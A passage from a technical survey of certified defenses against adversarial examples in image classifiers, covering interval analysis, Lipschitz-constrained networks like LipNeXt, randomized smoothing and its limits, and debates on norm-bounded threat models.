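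The best empirical defense on CIFAR-10 has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 40 points more than the best certified accuracy in the table. Either the certified networks are much more robust than their proofs establish, or they are more fragile than the empirically defended network.

For the seven-layer network at 8/255, the verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided. Even if the network is robust on all of them, its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Weak proofs therefore explain at most 1.3 of the 40 points, and the network fails on the rest. True robust accuracy is less certain at 2/255, where it lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

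Most of the 40-point gap seems to come from scale. Mao and colleagues also trained their seven-layer network adversarially, and the better of two methods kept 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, seven points above certified training with the same architecture. The other 33 points separate this small network from the leading networks, which are far larger and often learn from millions of synthetic images. With certified training, larger networks have not yet raised certified accuracy at 8/255, and the wide network in the table does slightly worse than the ordinary one. This split is approximate, since a better attack could lower the empirical figures.

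Weak proofs matter much more for networks trained without bounds. Mao and colleagues could not certify their adversarially trained networks on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Attacks at 8/255 had failed on more than a third of the test set. The networks are probably robust on some of those images, but current verifiers cannot prove it.

### What intervals can certify in principle

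If progress has stalled, the cause might lie in interval analysis itself. Two theoretical papers with overlapping authors seem to give opposite answers.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set can be approximated by a ReLU network that interval propagation analyzes accurately. For any tolerance δ above zero, there is a network for which the lower and upper bounds computed on every box of inputs in the set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over that box. So if a continuous classifier is robust on some dataset with some margin, a ReLU network exists that is also robust on it, and interval propagation can prove that. The theorem doesn't limit the size of that network or guarantee that training would find it.

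Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved two negative results. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The second result concerns networks with one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. For every radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α. The points are 2 apart, so the regions around them do not overlap and a robust classifier does exist.

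The positive theorem and the three-point theorem are compatible because they fix the network and the requirement in opposite orders. In the positive theorem, the tolerance is set first, and a network is then chosen to meet it. In the three-point theorem, the network is chosen first, and the requirement can then be made tight enough that the network fails it. The result about many points does allow a new network for each radius, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, while the positive theorem allows more.

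The function |x| shows how both can hold. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −t and t, each term lies between 0 and t, so interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2t, twice the true maximum. It adds the maximum of each term, although the first occurs only at x = t and the second only at x = −t. No ReLU network for |x| avoids this overestimate on very short intervals around zero, because no neuron can cap the sum until the sum reaches some fixed height.

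A larger network can make that height as small as we like. Cut the graph of |x| between −1 and 1 into N horizontal slices, each 1/N high, and let a separate group of neurons compute

$$s_k(x)=\min\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac{k}{N}\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-\tfrac{k}{N}\big),\ \tfrac1N\Big),\qquad k=0,\dots,N-1.$$

The slices add up to |x|, and one more ReLU per slice computes the cap, since min(s, 1/N) = 1/N − ReLU(1/N − s). On the interval from −t to t, every slice wholly below height t contributes exactly 1/N to the bound, however much the two sides overcount. Only the slice that contains height t can contribute too much, and the total error is at most 1/(2N), or 0.005 with 100 slices. But for any fixed N, the bound is still twice the true maximum when t is below 1/(2N). The proof by Baader, Mirman and Vechev also cuts the function into slices.

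Neither theorem explains why certified accuracy at 8/255 has stayed near 35%. If a robust classifier exists, the positive theorem shows that intervals can certify higher accuracy, so the obstacle must be the size of the network required or the difficulty of finding it by training.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The second route needs no verifier. Suppose a network maps an image to a list of scores F(x), one per label, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing the image by an L2 distance r then changes the list of scores by at most r.

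Let Δ be the change in the scores. For a wrong label j to overtake the winning label y, the difference Δ_j − Δ_y must be at least as large as the winner's margin M over its closest rival. But

$$\Delta_j-\Delta_y=\Delta\cdot(e_j-e_y)\;\le\;\|\Delta\|_2\,\|e_j-e_y\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,r,$$

where e_j is the list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The square root of 2 appears because the worst case raises one score and lowers another by equal amounts. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is below

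$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the top score is 0.34 above the next one, the certified radius is 0.34/1.414, or about 0.24. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this radius covers changing one value by 61 levels or every value by about one level. An ordinary run of the network gives the margin, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

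These radii are not comparable with the L-infinity limits above. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph has an L2 length of 1.74, while papers on these networks usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 0.14 to 0.42. A certified accuracy of 70% at an L2 radius of 0.14 is therefore not an improvement on the 35% that certified training reaches at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

### Why the layers are orthogonal

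The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. In a network not designed to keep this bound tight, the product is usually far larger than the true constant. Twenty layers that each double some distance give a bound of about a million, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

Making every layer's constant 1 solves that problem but can create another. If each layer shrinks differences by a tenth, only 12% of a difference survives twenty layers, and the margins become tiny. An orthogonal matrix avoids both, because it only rotates or reflects. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show, the proof takes one line. If WᵀW is the identity matrix, then

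$$\|W(x-x')\|^2=(x-x')^\top W^\top W(x-x')=\|x-x'\|^2.$$

ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs either, but they can reduce it to zero, since −1 and −2 both become 0. Designers therefore prefer operations that preserve distances better, such as sorting values or taking absolute values.

An ordinary gradient step would make W no longer orthogonal. Some designers add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this keeps W only roughly orthogonal. Others compute W from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, the free parameter could be an angle and W the rotation by that angle. For large matrices, such formulas take a lot of computation, and the program must repeat it at every training step.

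### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every training step. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite series, but when the step is small, *LipNeXt* uses only the first three terms. It corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

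LipNeXt also drops convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels through a small grid of weights. The paper proves that, on a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid contains a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the picture, so LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

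LipNeXt is fast. With a billion parameters, it takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, on a machine with eight graphics processors. An earlier design, BRONet, takes 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

Part of this speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, which could undermine the guarantee because the certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. If each of 64 matrices stretched distances by 0.1%, the real bound would be 1.066 and every stated radius would be about 7% too large. Brau and colleagues point out that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

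While writing a formally verified certifier, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the standard program for GloRo, an older method. Brau and colleagues report that this program could certify a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of them.

The CIFAR-10 results of Hu and colleagues include several earlier Lipschitz designs. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three L2 radii, and "generated" means the training data included synthetic images.

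| Network | Parameters | Generated | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
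| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest network would be accurate enough for many purposes. It classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 81.7% at radius 36/255. But that radius is about 0.14, less than a third of the usual L2 limit of 0.5, and certified accuracy falls to 55.8% at 0.42.

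Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Work on randomized smoothing, the subject of the next section, commonly uses a radius of 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated | L2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
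| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's gain at radius 1 is large, at eight points over LiResNet. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has about 4% as many parameters but was also trained on generated images. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so it is not yet known how the two would compare there if both used them.

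### Have the gains levelled off?

The gains from widening LipNeXt have not levelled off. Hu and colleagues tested different sizes on a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1. They widened the network four times, roughly doubling the parameters each time, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 layers to 64 added 0.7 points, but increasing it to 128 added nothing more.

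The steady gain is only about 1.8 points per doubling in network size, though, so going from 30% to 60% would take about 17 doublings, or a network over 100,000 times as large. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far. On the full ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

Making a network larger also helps only if there is enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lowered it at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the parameters again helped at all three radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so the data must also grow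 by a constant factor for each further gain.

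## What does voting over noisy copies guarantee?

Randomized smoothing works with any network, while certified training and Lipschitz networks restrict the network to make proofs about it easy. Smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each one, has the network classify them all, and returns the label with the most votes. Whatever the network is, a small change to the input can shift only a limited share of the votes, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

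*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof of this kind. It used differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics so that no single person's record affects the result much. Applied to pixels instead of records, the theory limits how much a small change to the image can affect the average output. This bound was loose, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact bound for Gaussian noise and L2 changes.

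### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is independent in every pixel value and has standard deviation σ. Suppose label A wins with probability p_A and no other label has a probability above p_B. Then g returns A for every change with an L2 length below

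$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Most programs set the runner-up's probability p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

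The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size or architecture. As a function of the image, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so smoothing gives any network the property that LipNeXt, discussed in the previous section, has to build in layer by layer.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Two labels are enough to show how the proof works. On the original image x, the network gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies. A fixed attack δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, and we want to know how far A's share can fall. Since p is all we know about the network, we have to find the network with that p for which A's share falls the most.

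That network gives label B to some region of the image space, and the region has probability 1 − p when the noise is centred on x. The worst region is the one whose probability grows most when the centre moves. Take a point that lies a distance t from x in the direction of the attack. Moving the centre multiplies the probability density there by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2t\|\delta\|-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

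For a given attack, this factor depends only on t and grows with it. The worst region therefore consists of the points furthest in the attack's direction, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Only one dimension now matters. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to it. A's share falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

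which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, an attack of length 0.5 can't push the share below 61%, and it takes a length of 0.64 to reach 50%.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the network could have a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change to the input longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote probabilities at the original input, but the vote picks a different label after the change.

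### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the program first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that label. It needs fresh copies because a label chosen for doing well in one batch tends to have an inflated share of the votes in that batch. From the count, the program calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, the program uses it in the radius formula. Otherwise, it abstains.

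The bound can be wrong by chance. Each certificate usually has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that is too large, so up to a thousand in a million certificates would be false on average. This is a weaker guarantee than the deterministic proofs of the last two sections provide.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 10,000 copies get the same label. The true probability might still be slightly below 1, because a label with probability p wins every one of n votes with probability pⁿ. At an error rate of 0.001, the best lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = 0.001:

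$$p=0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.9993,\qquad R=0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9993)\approx 1.60.$$

No image can get a larger radius with this noise and this number of samples, even if the network gives every image the same label. The limit grows slowly with more samples, from 1.91 with 100,000 to 2.17 with a million.

More noise raises the limit too, but it makes the copies harder to recognise. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 pixels and 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194, over a hundred times the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. Ordinary networks aren't trained on such noisy images and do badly on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on noisy pictures. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, and each certificate took 110 seconds.

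A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program labelled 65% of all test images correctly and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Inside the certified radius, an attacker can't change the label of g, but may be able to make the program abstain by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly even.

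### Denoise first, then classify

Training a classifier on noise lowers its accuracy and prevents people from using the best existing classifiers. Denoised smoothing instead puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures, and they learn to do it by restoring images to which the training program has added Gaussian noise. The training images have the form

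$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t sets how much of the picture survives. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so the program multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t and chooses the α_t that satisfies σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. The diffusion model then estimates the clean picture, and an ordinary classifier labels it. Neither network needs further training.

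Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues use only one. Each step of the usual process adds some fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with invented detail. The result looks sharper but may show a different object, while a single step gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful. The fresh noise seems to be the main problem, since a process with 18 steps and no fresh noise did better than one step on CIFAR-10, though it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model for every copy.

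Diffusion models also work better than denoisers built for a single noise level. In one CIFAR-10 experiment at σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range of levels.

The table below shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at each L2 radius. The row for Cohen and colleagues uses the best noise level for each radius, and the radius 0 column gives standard accuracy.

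| Method | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | best of three | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 samples on ImageNet, which limits the certified radius to 0.80 with σ = 0.25 and 1.60 with σ = 0.5.

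At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies 54.3% of images, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, a version of smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The comparison somewhat overstates smoothing's advantage, because its classifiers were also trained on a larger collection of photographs. Smoothing's certificates can also be wrong by chance, and they require thousands of runs of the network, while LipNeXt's require one.

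The diffusion method's advantage shrinks when the noise is heavy. At a radius of 3, the best network trained specially for smoothing certified 23.4% of ImageNet images, ten points more than the diffusion method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model again invents content, this time because the noise leaves so little of the picture. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier only on denoised images that it labels confidently, since low confidence is often a sign of invented content. Updating about 1% of the classifier's weights was enough to improve on earlier denoised smoothing at every radius tested.

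The ImageNet certificates take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report that one pass through the denoiser and the classifier takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor handling 32 images at a time. Certifying an image requires 10,000 passes, which would take about four hours if the 1.5 seconds applies to each image, or about eight minutes if it applies to the whole batch.

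### A noise level for each image

Heavy noise certifies some images at large radii, where light noise certifies none, but it certifies fewer at small radii. The best noise level varies from image to image, so choosing it separately for each one would help. But the proof assumes that the noise level stays the same when the attacker changes the image. If a small change could switch the program to another level, the votes before and after the attack would no longer be comparable.

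Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified radius. They ensure this by smoothing the choice of noise level as well. One network chooses the level by a vote over noisy copies, which gives the choice its own certified radius. A second network then classifies copies with the chosen noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two steps' radii, and the steps share the error rate of 0.001. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

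Their ImageNet results include fixed-noise versions of the diffusion method and Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

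Dual smoothing beats Multiscale by five to seven points at radii of 0.5 and 1, but the fixed noise level of 0.5 beats both at every radius up to 1.5, even though its classifier was not fine-tuned. At a radius of 2, that fixed level scores zero because 10,000 samples are too few to certify a radius that large with so little noise. The heavier fixed noise and Multiscale both beat dual smoothing at that radius. Dual smoothing therefore mainly suits someone who needs a single system to cover both small and large radii, since a fixed noise level chosen for one radius does better at that radius.

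In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a dual certificate took 22.6 seconds per input on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. For the ImageNet version, Sun and colleagues ran 128 graphics processors for 42 hours to find the best noise level for each training image.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Most inputs to a deployed system are not attacks, so running the network thousands of times on each one wastes compute. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs. On average over those future inputs, the test is guaranteed to approve, at most 5% of the time, an answer that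 an attack has changed.

The smoothing theorem gives the safety margin. Suppose the attacker can make changes of up to 0.14 and σ is 0.5. If an event has probability q on noisy copies of the clean image, the attack can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 0.14/0.5). To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, the simplest version of the method sets a threshold that keeps them below about 2.7% on the noisy sample.

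With these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing approved 70.1% of inputs, using 2,000 network runs for each. The faster test approved 56.1% using 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label by vote, and the measured error was 2.3%. If the program computes the full certificate whenever the faster test doesn't approve an input, it approves 72.4% and needs 829 runs on average.

This is a useful filter, but it is not a certificate in the sense used so far, because it proves nothing about any particular image. An attacker who can choose which image to alter can look for one on which the test fails. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if 56% of them pass the test, up to one in eleven of the approved answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

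Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid running the network on noisy copies. They run it once, approximate its response to noise with a linear formula, and draw the votes from the resulting probability distribution. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this is up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. Their confidence bound, which they present as a formal guarantee, describes votes drawn from the approximation, not from the network. Linear approximations are reliable only for small noise, and smoothing uses very large noise, so the stated radii deserve less trust than those computed from votes by the network itself.

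### Counting only some of the votes

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count the votes of the rest. This gives clearer majorities, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that using the filtered vote shares in the usual formula can produce false certificates. If nine copies in ten are discarded and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label has won only 9% of all the copies. The theorem applies to the 9%, because the share of copies kept can also change when the image changes.

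An example with a single number as input shows the error. Let σ be 1, and suppose the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1, labeling the first group 0 and the second 1. By symmetry, the winning label changes at zero, so an input of −0.1 is 0.1 away from a different label. Label 0 wins 57.6% of the surviving votes for this input, and the usual formula turns that share into a radius of 0.19, almost twice the true distance.

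Counting the discarded copies in the total repairs the certificate. Label 0 then has probability Φ(−0.9) and label 1 has Φ(−1.1), so

$$R=\tfrac12\big(-0.9-(-1.1)\big)=0.1,$$

which is exactly right. The repair needs no extra runs of the network and leaves its predictions unchanged. Khilji and colleagues also proved that the filtered shares are safe if the set of surviving inputs is convex. The filter in the example keeps two separate pieces, so it is not. The error occurs in practice too: on a confidence filter that other researchers had released, they found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii.

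### The dimension barrier

Everything so far concerns L2 changes. An L2 certificate also covers some L-infinity changes, because changing each of d values by at most r gives an L2 length of at most r√d. An L2 radius of R therefore covers an L-infinity radius of R/√d. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, and an L2 radius of 1 becomes

$$\frac{1}{388}\approx 0.0026\approx\frac{0.66}{255}.$$

This is less than one brightness level. Covering a change of one level in every value requires an L2 radius of 1.52, and the diffusion method certifies at most 38% of images at that radius.

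The conversion weakens the guarantee less on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 2/255 corresponds to an L2 length of 0.43, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at 0.5 also holds at 2/255. The best certified training in the previous section reached 66.0% at that limit, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier. At 8/255, however, the L2 length is 1.74. Dual smoothing certifies only 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while certified training reaches 35.5% at 8/255.

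Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind helps against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes to all values, but three papers from 2020 showed that no such improvement is available for L-infinity attacks. For L1, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, certified 25% of ImageNet images at a radius of 4 with uniform noise, compared with 14% for the previous best method. Another kind of training raised this to 39%.

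Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the simplest argument. It covers any noise that is independent in each value, with the same symmetric and continuous distribution. Imagine a network that looks only at the sum of all d values. An attack that adds ε to every value moves the sum by dε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. The attack therefore dominates once ε is more than a few times σ/√d. Working this out gives an upper limit on any L-infinity radius that the vote probabilities can prove:

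$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of 0.76/255 on an ImageNet image. The limit for all noise of this kind is 2.3/255, so better noise could increase the radius by a factor of three at most.

Adding more noise raises the limit. However, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that gives L-infinity robustness for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d in almost every pixel. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and 10,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.8, nearly four times the range from black to white.

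Yang and colleagues proved the most general version, which covers every kind of noise, even noise that varies with the input. They require a useful smoothing scheme to meet two conditions. First, a label that wins by a fixed margin must keep its majority everywhere within the certified radius. Second, for any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must be able to tell them apart through the noise, which excludes noise that makes all inputs look alike. Under these conditions, if the required margin is small enough, the certified L-infinity radius can be at most a constant divided by √d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

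The second condition is stricter than image classification usually requires. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at an L-infinity distance of 1, so they must remain distinguishable under the noise, even though few labels depend on one pixel. Cohen and colleagues had already observed that a picture can tolerate more noise at a higher resolution. If every pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 equal pixels, averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The L2 radius and √d then both grow by a factor of four, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. The barrier therefore matters most when the extra pixels carry new detail that the classifier needs. Still, Carlini and colleagues used the same three noise levels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

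### Using more than the vote

This is a method barrier, because all three results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same vote probabilities. The worst case is a network that adds up all the pixels, and a real image classifier may be nothing like that. A certificate that used more information about the actual network could rule out that worst case and prove a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier.

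Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* how far the ordinary certificate can fall short of a perfect one. They consider noise spread evenly over a ball around the input, and a network that gives the wrong label only inside an extremely thin cone. No allowed attack can change the majority, so a perfect certificate would approve the input with near certainty. But when the input moves slightly in a high-dimensional space, most of the shifted ball lies outside the original one. The ordinary certificate is computed without any information about the network's labels there, so it has to count them all as wrong and proves almost nothing.

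Stronger certificates also seem possible for real networks. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that if the correct label's share of the vote rises when the noise ball grows slightly, the ordinary certificate understates robustness. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

Their remedy is to keep one noise distribution for the predictions and evaluate the network under several others when computing the certificate, which doesn't affect accuracy. With enough distributions, the certificate can get arbitrarily close to the perfect one. In general, though, the number of distributions their construction needs grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes it infeasible for images unless something is already known about the shape of the network's decision boundary.

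Practical attempts have gained much less. A 2019 method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and coauthors uses the network's whole distribution of outputs instead of only the top label's share. Yang and colleagues say it is 100 times slower than certificates based on the vote alone, and Ettedgui and colleagues describe its certificates as only slightly better. Other researchers have used the rate at which the vote changes as the image changes. This gives larger radii, but for images even these first derivatives take an extremely large amount of computation.

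## Which attacks other than small overall changes have provable defenses?

The certificates described so far cover attackers who may change every pixel slightly, but few real attackers limit themselves to such changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers who send pictures make them from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to.

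Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most pictures it is a large change in any norm. The shift changes a pixel's value by all 255 levels where black meets white.

### What a norm certificate is worth

An image that has already been attacked can still have a certificate, so Cullen and colleagues worry that users will overinterpret certificates and neglect other protections. They add that an attacker who can see certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

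Certificates are more useful than this suggests if the attacker is limited. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most r, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than r. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the model gives it the same label and the attack has failed. The label may still be wrong, but only if the model also mislabels the original.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm certificates as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A norm ball has an exact definition, unlike "looks the same to a person", which nobody can formally define, and a proof about the ball ends the cycle of broken defenses for that set of changes. They concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defenses.

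The minimum-requirement argument is sound in that an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, but it doesn't show that the protection is worth the lost accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Their objection is strong at 8/255, where certified networks do so badly on unaltered photographs.

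### Counting the votes an attack can reach

Some attacks can change part of the data by any amount but can't change the rest. Examples include a sticker on a sign and a few false entries in a training set. A defender can split the data into pieces, have a classifier vote on each piece, and count how many votes the attack can change.

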